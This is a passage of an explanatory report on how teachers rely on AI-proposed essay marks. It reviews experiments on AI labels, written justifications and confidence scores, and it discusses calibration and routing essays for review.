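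Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22 per cent larger. This figure is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the colleague-label average of 1.384. The raw averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14 per cent. The adjustment compares teachers in the same county and subject and allows for differences in age, education, experience and how leniently they had marked an earlier exercise. Each teacher saw a randomly assigned label, so both figures estimate the same effect, and the adjusted one should be more precise. Its interval, about 8 to 36 per cent, includes both figures.

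With lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers were about as bad at correcting an AI's generous mark as a colleague's. Under either label, they ended further from the fair mark after seeing a lenient mark (1.8 or 1.9 points away) than after seeing a harsh one (1.4 or 1.6 points). Some of them may also dislike giving anyone a 2 out of 10, whatever mark they have seen.

The result for harsh marks is more secure than the conclusion that teachers' deference to AI depends on the direction of the error. The interval for lenient marks reaches 0.41, so it includes the 0.30 effect found for harsh marks. Showing that the two effects differ requires a direct test of the difference. Goulas and colleagues ran one and report a significant result. But if the two published estimates were independent, their difference of 0.41 would have a standard error of about 0.28 and a p-value of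 about 0.14. Their model may give a smaller standard error because teachers from the same counties saw both versions, in which case the conclusion depends on how the model accounts for those shared counties.

Another reason for caution is that the experiment's public plan does not mention harsh and lenient errors. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered in December 2024, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to give 600 teachers one of two labels, half with each, and measure how close their marks came to the first grader's. Combining the two versions of the final experiment gives an average label effect of roughly 0.10 points, with a margin of error of more than 0.25 either way. The planned comparison would therefore probably have been inconclusive, and the harsh result needs repeating.

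### Which teachers deferred more to the AI label

In the harsh version, some groups of teachers responded strongly to the AI label. The adjusted effect was 0.46 points for teachers younger than 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and could have been zero for older teachers, teachers with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither teaching experience nor general leniency seemed to matter. No group responded detectably to the label when the mark was too lenient.

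Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, such as those for younger and older teachers, so the differences between groups are uncertain. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups do not really differ. Younger teachers may also be more confident with technology, so the four findings are not necessarily separate. With this many characteristics compared, one or two could stand out by chance.

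The group names can also be misleading. Teachers rated their technological skills from −5 to +5, and the median was 4, so many in the lower group may have considered themselves quite capable. The humanities group included teachers of theology, art, sociology and economics, but the study placed Greek language teachers in a separate category with primary teachers. The finding about humanities teachers is therefore weak evidence about the language teachers who might mark essays like the one on phones.

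Monash University, where Megalokonomou works, reported in *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. That goes further than the study supports, because the group results measure how much the label changed each group's marks, not which group best corrected the AI's marks. Suppose younger teachers leave an average gap of 1.0 with the colleague label and 1.4 with the AI label, while older teachers leave 1.6 with both. The label then affects only the younger teachers, yet they still correct the AI's harsh marks better than the older teachers do.

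### Does perceived ability explain the deference?

After entering their mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to ask why the AI label had changed the harsh-case marks. This kind of calculation, called mediation analysis, multiplies two links:

Effect through ability = (effect of AI label on ability rating) × (link between ability rating and gap)

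The reported effect through ability is 0.218, or 73 per cent of the total, and the reported effect through responsibility is 0.143, or 47 per cent. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so they cannot be separate parts of one whole. The ability and responsibility ratings overlap heavily, and a teacher who considers the grader able will tend to consider it responsible too.

The signs pose a more serious problem. The effect through ability is positive, so the two links must be either both positive or both negative. Goulas and colleagues explain it with two positive links: the AI label made the grader seem more able, and teachers left a more able grader's harsh mark closer to 5. But they also write in the same article that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, with a smaller difference in the harsh one. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust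 AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou also said that teachers had rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague.

If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the first link is negative and the second must be negative too. Teachers who thought the grader more able would then have corrected its harsh mark more, whereas deferring to a competent machine would mean correcting it less. For example, if the label lowered the rating by 1 point, each extra point of perceived ability would have to go with a mark 0.218 points closer to 8. The article's main text gives the products but not the two separate links, so the contradiction remains, though other researchers could use the public anonymised data to settle it.

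Teachers' ratings of the AI's ability came closer to their ratings of a colleague's when the AI's mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness can make a grader seem competent, which might explain the smaller gap. It would still not explain why teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague they considered more able.

For lenient marks, teachers rated the AI lower, and lower ratings went with marks closer to the fair one. These links are consistent with Goulas and colleagues' conclusion that scepticism led teachers to correct lenient AI marks more aggressively. But the experiment did not find that teachers corrected these marks more than a colleague's, so the calculation may explain a difference that does not exist.

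The order of the questions is another weakness. The researchers asked for the ratings after the mark so that the rating questions could not influence it, but this means the ratings may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. A teacher who has just raised a 5 to an 8 has a reason to rate the grader poorly, and one who has kept the 5 has a reason to defend it. Goulas and colleagues call their analysis suggestive, and these data cannot support a stronger claim even if the signs turn out to be right.

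The harsh-case effect therefore still has no tested explanation. Teachers might assume that a strict program is applying a rule they have overlooked, whereas they know that a strict colleague may just be having a bad day. The effect occurred even though the teachers had doubts about AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and they rated the ethics of doing so at −1.3.

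### From five short answers to an essay

The Greek experiment gave teachers a list that settled which parts of the work were right. This let Goulas and colleagues study deference separately from the difficulty of judging the work, but it made the task unlike essay scoring, where no such list exists. They note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI's mark or judge more independently. The older exam studies make greater reliance plausible, since the senior examiners gave up most of their own standard on the English scripts, but those examiners were checking a trained colleague's marks rather than an AI's.

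The suggested mark was also wrong by 3 points out of 10, a large error that the list made easy to find. On a 20-point essay, a teacher could leave an error of one or two points uncorrected even if they didn't particularly defer to AI.

Each teacher made only one decision about a suggested mark, in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes. Teachers could not learn from the system's earlier successes and mistakes, and their marks did not affect real pupils. The suggestion came without a justification, which real systems usually provide.

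The main limitation for studying anchoring is that every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5. The experiment compares a 5 labelled as coming from AI with a 5 labelled as coming from a colleague, so it measures how the AI label changes the suggestion's influence. To measure the suggestion's full influence, some teachers would have to mark the same work without seeing one. All the teachers had marked a sample exercise without a suggestion at the start of the survey, but this served only to measure their general leniency.

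If every teacher would have counted correctly and given the harsh-case exercise an 8 without a suggestion, the AI's 5 moved their marks by an average of 1.58 points. The label accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3 of that, and the rest would have come from seeing the number at all. If some teachers would have missed the 8 anyway, because they ignored the list or disagreed with it, seeing the number would account for less.

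Goulas and colleagues write that the distribution of marks shows strong anchoring on the suggestion, citing clusters at "the benchmark grade", their term for the fair mark. But anchoring would produce a cluster at the suggested mark of 5. Clusters at the fair marks of 8 and 2 would mean that many teachers had corrected the error. The average gaps are consistent with strong anchoring but do not prove it.

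### Trials with a group that sees no AI mark

The same team has since registered an experiment that includes the missing comparison, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). Teachers were to mark several short pieces of invented student work, each shown at random with no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark and a brief rationale. The team planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers between September and November 2025 and to make some of the AI marks wrong on purpose. Comparing the marks teachers give after seeing a wrong AI mark with those they give after seeing none would measure how far the AI mark moves the teacher's, which the first experiment could not do. The registration contains no results.

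In January 2026, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Hedier Tajali registered a larger trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one real student's handwritten script in an online survey. A thousand teachers would work without AI, a thousand would have an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand would have an assistant that the researchers had prepared. The assistant would give fair guidance to half of this last group and consistently harsh guidance to the other half.

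The trial was due to run until 10 July 2026, but no results appear to have been published yet. On 21 August, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) still listed research on whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' biases among the team's future projects.

If teachers with the harsh assistant give lower marks than teachers without AI, the difference will measure how far harsh guidance moves a teacher's final mark. Comparing the harsh assistant with the fair one will separate the effect of harshness from the effect of having an assistant. However, teachers will have to ask the assistant for a mark rather than see one already on the screen. Some may never ask, so the average effect could be smaller than the effect on those who do.

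The researchers also put different names on identical scripts to test whether teachers mark them differently depending on who they think wrote them, and whether AI reduces any difference. A reduction would be welcome, but it could come from anchoring alone, because a shared suggestion draws all the marks closer together.

Suppose teachers working alone give a script 7.0 under one name and 6.4 under another, and the assistant's suggested score is 5.0. Teachers who move halfway to that score will give 6.0 and 5.7. The difference between the names falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but both marks are lower, and if the script deserved a 7, both are further from the right mark. The trial therefore has to report the marks themselves as well as the difference between names.

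The trial has no generous assistant, so it will not show whether teachers resist harsh guidance more or less than they resist generous guidance. Each teacher also marks only one script, so researchers cannot see whether suggested scores influence teachers less as they discover that the assistant is harsh.

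## What written justifications do to the teacher's decision

The Greek teachers saw only a score of 5 out of 10, but the teacher with the phone essay sees a 12 and a paragraph justifying it. That paragraph might help the teacher check the score. If it describes the essay as resting on a single example and the teacher finds two, the teacher has reason to doubt the 12. The paragraph might instead make the 12 more persuasive whether or not it is right, because a mark with four sensible reasons is harder to reject than a mark alone.

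Reasons can only help a teacher check a score if they are specific enough to compare with the essay. The comparison also has to take less effort than marking the essay afresh, and the teacher has to make it. Finally, wrong scores have to come with visibly worse reasons than right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

Odds that the score is right, after reading = odds before × P(convincing reasons | right score) / P(convincing reasons | wrong score)

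Suppose 80 of every 100 proposed scores are right. If the model writes convincing reasons for 90 per cent of its scores, whether right or wrong, reading those reasons leaves the chance that a score is right at 80 per cent. A teacher who becomes more willing to accept a score after reading them has no more evidence that it is right. If the model instead writes convincing reasons for 90 per cent of the right scores but only 45 per cent of the wrong ones, convincing reasons raise the chance that a score is right from 80 to 89 per cent, and unconvincing reasons lower it to 42 per cent.

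How often a justification persuades a teacher depends on the teacher as well as the model. A comment that an essay gives only one example convinces a teacher who has skimmed the essay, but not one who remembers a second example in the fourth paragraph. Persuasion is therefore the bigger danger when the teacher is in a hurry, has not yet formed an opinion of the essay, and is using a model that writes equally fluent justifications for wrong and right scores.

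### The tutoring experiment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, separated the effect of an AI's written reasons from the effect of its suggestion, using a simpler task than essay scoring. Participants read short messages in which tutors praised a student for solving a maths problem, and decided whether each message was effective praise. They had been trained to count praise as effective if it was specific and credited effort rather than talent, so "good job" did not qualify. Two senior tutors had labelled 216 such messages (kappa = 0.76), and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

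The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research panel. Each judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: with no AI, with a label from GPT-4 ("effective" or not), with the label and written reasons, with the label and highlighting of the relevant words, or with all three. Chen and colleagues chose the messages so that GPT-4's label was wrong on 4 of the 20 in each condition. The table gives the tutors' results.

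| Condition | Error rate on the 4 messages GPT-4 got wrong | Change from no AI | Error rate on the other 16 | Overall accuracy | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.516 | | 0.251 | 0.696 | 6.7 |
| Label | 0.660 | +0.144 | 0.206 | 0.703 | 5.9 |
| Label and reasons | 0.750 | +0.234 | 0.156 | 0.726 | 10.3 |
| Label and highlighting | 0.654 | +0.138 | 0.202 | 0.707 | 11.1 |
| Label, reasons and highlighting | 0.718 | +0.202 | 0.160 | 0.729 | 11.9 |

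Without any AI, the tutors made about 52 errors per 100 judgements on the messages that GPT-4 got wrong, so these were hard or debatable cases. Seeing GPT-4's label added about 14 errors per 100, and seeing its written reasons added another 9. Chen and colleagues count every error on these messages as over-reliance, including those that the tutors would have made anyway.

The statistical test for reasons pools both groups and compares all the conditions with written reasons to those with a label but no reasons. Reasons raised the error rate on these messages by about 6 percentage points (p = .004). That is less than the 9 points in the table because the online participants responded to reasons less than the tutors did. Highlighting had no detectable effect (p = .48).

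Reasons also made people more willing to accept correct labels. On the 16 messages that GPT-4 judged correctly, the tutors' error rate fell from 0.206 with a label alone to 0.156 with a label and reasons, and this effect was also significant across both groups (p = .004). In a set of 20 messages, tutors who saw reasons got on average 0.8 more of these 16 right and 0.36 more of the other four wrong than tutors who saw only labels. Their accuracy was therefore about 2 percentage points higher overall, but the effect of reasons on accuracy was not statistically significant.

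Seeing the model's reasons raised the tutors' accuracy by 0.050 when its label was correct and lowered it by 0.090 when the label was wrong. By the break-even formula from the co-grading discussion, reasons therefore help overall only if the model is right more than 0.090/(0.090 + 0.050), or about 64 per cent, of the time. GPT-4's labels were above this threshold in the experiment, at 80 per cent, but the tutors did not reach 80 per cent accuracy in any condition, so there was no complementary performance.

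The reasons also take time to read. Tutors took about 6 seconds per message when they saw only a label, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw reasons or highlighting. They had nothing else to do during the experiment, and Chen and colleagues ask whether overloaded teachers would skip the explanations and follow the AI.

The tutors relied on GPT-4 less than the online participants did. When shown only a label, they accepted a smaller share of its mistakes (0.660 against 0.755) but were wrong on a larger share of the messages it had labelled correctly (0.206 against 0.134). Since most labels were correct, this lowered their accuracy. Across all conditions, the tutors were right 71 per cent of the time and the online participants 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as under-reliance by experts. The tutors' expertise may not have helped much in this task, because without AI they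 were no more accurate than the online participants. They were also 22 years old on average, so they are a poor stand-in for teachers with a decade of marking experience.

When the label came with written reasons and no highlighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly in either kind of error. The reasons may have made the tutors less resistant, but with about 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference.

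The direction of these results is easier to apply to essays than their size. Each message had only two possible verdicts, so a tutor could not move partway towards the model's verdict, as a marker can by changing a score from 16 to 14. Judging a message also took about as long as reading the model's reasons. An essay takes minutes to judge, so a good comment could save effort by pointing to the paragraph that matters, but a comment on a long essay can also leave out much more. Chen and colleagues name essay grading as a task in which reliance may differ.

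The order of the suggestions may also have increased reliance. GPT-4's first five suggestions were always right, because the researchers did not want participants to lose confidence in it early. In a school, the system could make its worst mistake on the first essay, and the teacher might then be suspicious of every later comment.

### Other experiments with language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 American adults factual questions that people could not answer from memory, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

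Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Where there were no links, they rated how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The fraction in Bayes' rule was therefore close to 1 for these readers, so a convincing explanation gave them almost no evidence that the answer was right. An explanation also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65 per cent to 28 per cent. For a teacher, the equivalent of asking a follow-up question is going back to the essay.

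*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates each judged whether eight AI answers to science and maths problems were right, and four of the answers were wrong. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and most of the graduates could not solve them. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, another also saw a case for it, and a third saw a case for and against it. The fourth group saw the model's raw reasoning, and the fifth saw a summary of it.

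The table compares the three experiments. The first number in each pair is for the suggestion alone, and the second is for the suggestion with the addition.

| Experiment | Addition | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | Written reasons | 79% → 84% | 66% → 75% |
| Chen and colleagues, online participants | Written reasons | 87% → 89% | 76% → 80% |
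| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Case for the answer | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Case for and against | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |

Participants in the Kim experiment accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

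In all three experiments, people accepted both wrong and right suggestions more often when they saw reasons that only supported the suggestion. Acceptance of wrong suggestions rose more than acceptance of right ones among the tutors, but less in the other two experiments. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their own figures show slightly better judgments with such explanations. People who saw a case for the answer judged 58 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

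In Palod and colleagues' results, both the two-sided explanation and the summary of the model's reasoning made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the summary had a smaller effect. The paper describes only the two-sided explanation as doing this. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the two-sided explanation's 7-point reduction in wrong answers accepted is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

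A second experiment, in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), supports the idea. People answered test questions with help from Llama 3.1. When those with high trust in the model saw an argument for a different answer, their over-reliance fell from 56 to 42 per cent. In essay scoring, the system could show an argument for a 15 next to its proposed 12. However, both experiments used questions with one correct answer. Almost any essay contains some passages that support a 12 and others that support a 15, so seeing both arguments may not help the teacher choose between the two scores.

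In the Kim experiment, links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. Careful people may open more links, which could explain some of this difference. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. In essay scoring, the source is the essay itself, which is always genuine and already on the screen, but a teacher can ignore it just as easily.

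People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70 per cent) than when it was consistent (83 per cent). In one case, the chatbot answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have caused part of the difference. The equivalent on a marking screen is a comment that lists nine language errors next to a mark that allows for two.

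Readers also misjudge which explanations show how a model works. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 57 per cent of the raw reasoning. Teachers using Xiao and colleagues' system, where one module often produces the score and another writes the comment, could make the same mistake.

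Having their own opinion gives people some protection against bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people got no feedback on the accuracy of a language model's advice, it changed their answers 89 per cent of the time if they had started out unsure and 44 per cent of the time if they had started out confident. The figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. When people were told the correct answer after each question, they learned to rely less on a bad adviser. Teachers seldom get this kind of feedback, because nobody later tells them the phone essay's reference score.

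### When explanations reduced over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong suggestions partly because checking them takes too much effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change over-reliance. In harder mazes, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people with the answer alone. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

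A highlighted route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it is quick to check. Finding the route may take minutes, but following it takes seconds, and any place where it runs through a wall is obvious. For the tutors, however, reading GPT-4's reasons took about as long as judging the message. On this account, the reasons failed to protect the tutors from over-reliance because reading them saved no work.

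Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached that answer. On this view, a comment about a missing conclusion can be useful even if the model scored the essay by its length, provided the teacher can see that the conclusion is missing.

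Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, only three showed the same benefit, and those three showed it without the explanations too. Written reasons appear in both groups, as they helped people answer trivia questions but not predict share prices. None of the tasks was essay scoring, and the split is probably less clean than it looks because Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were known.

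Some claims in essay comments take longer to check than others. If the model writes that the tenses are inconsistent and quotes a sentence, the teacher can confirm the error in seconds. If it writes that the argument rests on a single example, no quotation can confirm this, and the teacher has to read the rest of the essay to check that there are no others. Claims about language therefore tend to be quicker to check than claims about content, which earns the most marks in the phone essay's rubric. Even if every claim is true, the teacher still has to judge whether the faults add up to a 12 or a 14.

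Making a score easy to check also doesn't ensure that teachers will check it. The Greek teachers could find the fair mark by counting the right answers on a list of five, yet they often missed it. They may have had little reason to check carefully, since Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, whatever mark the teacher entered. The maze studies suggest that higher stakes would have led to more checking. Teachers care more about real marks, but checking an essay takes much more work than checking a list of five answers.

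### A misleading comment made of true quotations

A comment can quote an essay accurately and still defend the wrong score. Suppose the phone essay is 500 words long, in six paragraphs, and deserves 15 marks: 7 for content, 4 for language and 4 for structure. In this invented rubric, a clear position with one developed example earns 5 for content. Two developed examples and a reply to an objection earn 7. The model proposes 5, 4 and 3, which makes 12, and writes:

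> The position is clear ("Schools should not ban phones"), but its only support is the example of the bus that broke down ("I rang my mum and she came"). The second half repeats the first ("As I said, phones keep us safe"). The tenses are inconsistent ("we waited and the driver says"), and the ending is abrupt ("So that is why").

The model has left out the essay's third and fourth paragraphs. In the third, the pupil admits that phones distract people in lessons and suggests locking them away until break. In the fourth, she describes a classmate with diabetes who checks her blood sugar on her phone. A teacher who has read only the quotations has seen 29 words of the essay, or about 6 per cent.

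| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Are the quotations in the essay? | Yes, all five |
| Do the marks add up? | Yes, 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 |
| Does the comment fit the content mark? | Yes, one developed example earns 5 |
| Do the unquoted paragraphs meet the requirements for a higher mark? | Yes, paragraphs 3 and 4 meet those for a 7 |

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how flawed reasoning affects users' trust, distinguishes reasoning that is incomplete, inconsistent or invented. The teacher would catch an invented passage by looking up the quotations, and an inconsistency by comparing the comment with the marks. This comment is incomplete, so it passes the first three checks. Each check it passes may make the teacher more confident in the 12.

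The fourth check works because the teacher starts from the rubric instead of the comment. The teacher looks up what a 7 requires, then reads the paragraphs the model did not quote to see whether the pupil has done it. The diabetic classmate is a second developed example, and the lockers are a reply to an objection, so content rises from 5 to 7. The fourth paragraph also disproves the claim that the second half only repeats the first, so structure rises from 3 to 4 and the total to 15. To catch a score that is too high, the teacher would look for requirements of the proposed mark that the essay does not meet.

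The comment's claim of "a single example" is a useful clue because the teacher can refute it by finding one counterexample. But a teacher who finds the diabetic classmate may still discount that example because of automation bias. To correct the mark, the teacher has to compare the paragraph with the rubric and trust the result over the comment.

### A trial of short rationales with teachers

None of these experiments tested what a written reason does when a teacher sees a wrong mark. Goulas and colleagues registered a trial in September 2025 that could test this, although not with essays. It compares no AI mark, an AI mark, and an AI mark with a rationale. The rationale was to be one sentence long, accompanied by brief context about the task or rubric. The researchers planned to measure how often teachers accepted right and wrong suggestions, how heavy they found the workload, and how much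 the marks varied between teachers.

The trial was due to end in January 2026, but no results appear to have been published.

When results do appear, the figure to look for is the difference between two changes:

Effect on discrimination = (rise in acceptance of right grades) − (rise in acceptance of wrong grades)

If the rationale raises both by 10 points, the effect is zero and the rationale has only persuaded people. The effect was 5 − 9 = −4 points for the tutors in the praise experiment and 14 − 4 = +10 points for people who saw a one-sided explanation of an exam answer.

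The trial may be too small to show which of these is closer to the truth for teachers. The plan was for 500 teachers in each condition. If each made one decision about a right grade and one about a wrong grade, the standard error would be about 3 points for a change in acceptance and about 4.5 points for the difference between two changes. The trial could then probably detect a 9-point rise in the acceptance of wrong grades, but not a 4-point fall in discrimination. The estimates would be more precise if each teacher marked several pieces under each condition, which the plan also seems to allow.

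The design is also limited because it always shows the rationale and the context together. If teachers who see both catch more wrong grades, the rationale may have helped them, or they may simply have needed a reminder of the rubric.

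## Confidence scores and the choice of essays for close review

Some systems show the mark and justification with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the mark is to be right. If the phone essay's 12 has a confidence score of 0.4 and the next essay's 16 has 0.9, a teacher with little time could read the phone essay closely and skim the other. This works only if wrong marks tend to have low confidence scores and teachers respond sensibly to those scores.

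### How a system estimates its confidence

A classifier such as the fast module calculates a probability for every possible mark, and Xiao and colleagues standardise these probabilities and use them as confidence scores. Suppose the classifier gives 12 a probability of 0.4, 13 a probability of 0.3 and 11 a probability of 0.2. Its confidence in exactly 12 is 0.4, but the probability that the right mark is within a point of 12 is 0.9. A teacher has to know which of these two probabilities a confidence score describes before deciding that 0.4 is low.

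When a language model writes its mark as text, a developer can look up the probability the model gave to that token. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, argue that the model has in effect committed to a decision before it writes the mark, so the probability is a poor indicator of whether the decision is right. For example, if the model has just written that the phone essay rests on a single example and ends abruptly, it may give a low mark a very high probability, even if the essay deserves a higher one.

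Developers can also run the model several times and count how often it gives the same mark:

Agreement = runs that give the final mark / all runs

If four of five runs give the phone essay a 12, the agreement is 0.8. Repeated runs can detect random errors but not systematic ones. Scorer E, which always gives strong essays two points too few, would have perfect agreement. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, more than 80 per cent of the language models' scores stayed the same over three runs at the least random setting, but GPT-4's scores agreed poorly with the teachers'. Corsi and colleagues' results showed that agreement between different companies' models has the same weakness.

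The easiest method is to have the model write a confidence score, for instance from 1 to 10, along with its mark. This score is generated text, like the justification, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the marks are right. Of all the marks with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. To check this, a school can group essays by confidence score and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right marks. In this invented check of 1,000 essays, a mark counts as right if it is less than three points from the reference score:

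| Average confidence | Essays | Right marks | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 388 | 97% |
| 0.93 | 300 | 277 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The system is well calibrated at the top but overconfident in the third group, where its confidence implies 85 per cent accuracy but it is right on only 75 per cent of essays. Researchers usually summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.007 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.03, even though the gap in the third group is 10 percentage points. A single class is too small for this check, because with 20 essays in a group, the share of right marks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The reference scores also have to come from teachers who have not seen the model's marks.

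To help a teacher choose essays for review, confidence scores have to be higher for right marks than for wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A system that is right 75 per cent of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.75 to every mark is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the teacher decide which essays to read. Researchers measure how well the scores separate right marks from wrong ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right mark has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate them no better than chance.

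### Tests on science answers

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on seven open models. The models decided whether answers in chemistry, general science and electronics met a rubric requirement, and on average they judged 69 to 78 per cent of the answers correctly. Their written confidence scores were the best calibrated, with an average gap of 0.17 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.23 for agreement over five runs and 0.24 for token probabilities.

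Most of the confidence scores were too high to help much in choosing answers to review. Together, 86 per cent of the written scores and token probabilities were above 0.8. All five runs agreed on 89.5 per cent of answers, far more than the models got right. Even the best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average AUC of only 0.67 with its written scores. If a school accepted errors in 5 per cent of unchecked grades, it could leave only 11.5 per cent of the general science answers to this model. The highest share for any model was 19.5 per cent.

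Cong and colleagues obtained a different ranking with a smaller model from the same family, GPT-OSS-20B, on general science answers. They first adjusted each type of confidence score using human-marked answers. After this adjustment, agreement between runs had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 0.03, but the gap was 0.28 in its worst group of answers. The two studies therefore do not settle which method is best.

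Combining all three types of score with the length of the answer and a measure of its ambiguity gave better results. Ambiguity was measured by grouping answers with similar wording and checking whether human markers had given different marks within a group. The combined score reduced the worst gap to 0.10. The model graded 70 per cent of all answers correctly. When the 40 per cent with the lowest confidence were set aside, it was right on about 90 per cent of the remaining answers.

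By the same figures, the model was right on only about 41 per cent of the answers set aside, which is worse than guessing between right and wrong. The combined score could identify a group with such low accuracy because it had learned from about 460 human-marked answers, which the grading model had not seen. The ambiguity measure may not work as well on essays, which are rarely as alike as pupils' answers to a science question often are.

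### A range of marks

In *Beyond the Score*, Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) tested conformal prediction on essays. This method expresses a model's confidence as a set of plausible marks, which should include the reference score for at least 90 per cent of essays. They trained a model on marked essays, then used other marked essays to choose a cut-off. For 90 per cent of those essays, the model gave the reference score a probability at or above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, the set for a new essay includes every mark with a probability of at least 0.15, which for the phone essay would be 11, 12 and 13.

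For one group of ASAP essays, scored from 2 to 12, Llama 3 8B gave each essay a set of possible marks. The sets contained 2.8 marks on average and included the reference score for 91 per cent of essays. The model's most likely mark matched the reference score for only 54 per cent. Karim and colleagues suggest treating a set with one mark as certain and sending essays with larger sets to a person.

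A system can meet the 90 per cent target and still be of little use. The researchers divided essays from a Cambridge English exam into three bands. The sets from a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, included the right band 95 per cent of the time, but they contained 2.3 of the three bands on average, and the model's QWK was only 0.16. Llama 3's sets were smaller on these essays but included the right band only 88 per cent of the time.

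The guarantee also depends on new essays resembling the ones used to find the cut-off. Karim and colleagues warn that new topics or different candidates could weaken it. Even when the guarantee holds overall, it can fail for a particular group. If the sets include the right mark for 94 per cent of essays by nine-tenths of pupils but only 54 per cent of essays by the other tenth, the average is still 90 per cent.

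### Routing essays by confidence

Routing means using the confidence score to decide who reviews an essay and how closely. Marks with high confidence get a light review, and a teacher reads the other essays carefully. In Xiao and colleagues' system, the slow module or a person takes over only when the fast module's confidence falls below 0.2. The fast module's QWK was clearly higher on essays with higher confidence scores, so the confidence score is informative.

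The co-grading experiment gives separate results for essays below the threshold. The markers presumably had the system's help on these too, so the table compares these results with the assisted results for all 50 essays.

| QWK | All 50 essays | Confidence below 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 0.7734 | 0.6809 | −0.09 |
| Trainee teachers | 0.6609 | 0.5680 | −0.09 |
| Model | 0.7302 | 0.5478 | −0.18 |

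Both the model and the markers did worse on the low-confidence essays, but the model's QWK fell about twice as far. Routing depends on this difference, because sending an essay to a teacher gains nothing if it is equally hard for both. On these essays, the experienced teachers' QWK was 0.13 higher than the model's. The trainees' was only 0.02 higher, so routing essays to them would probably achieve little.

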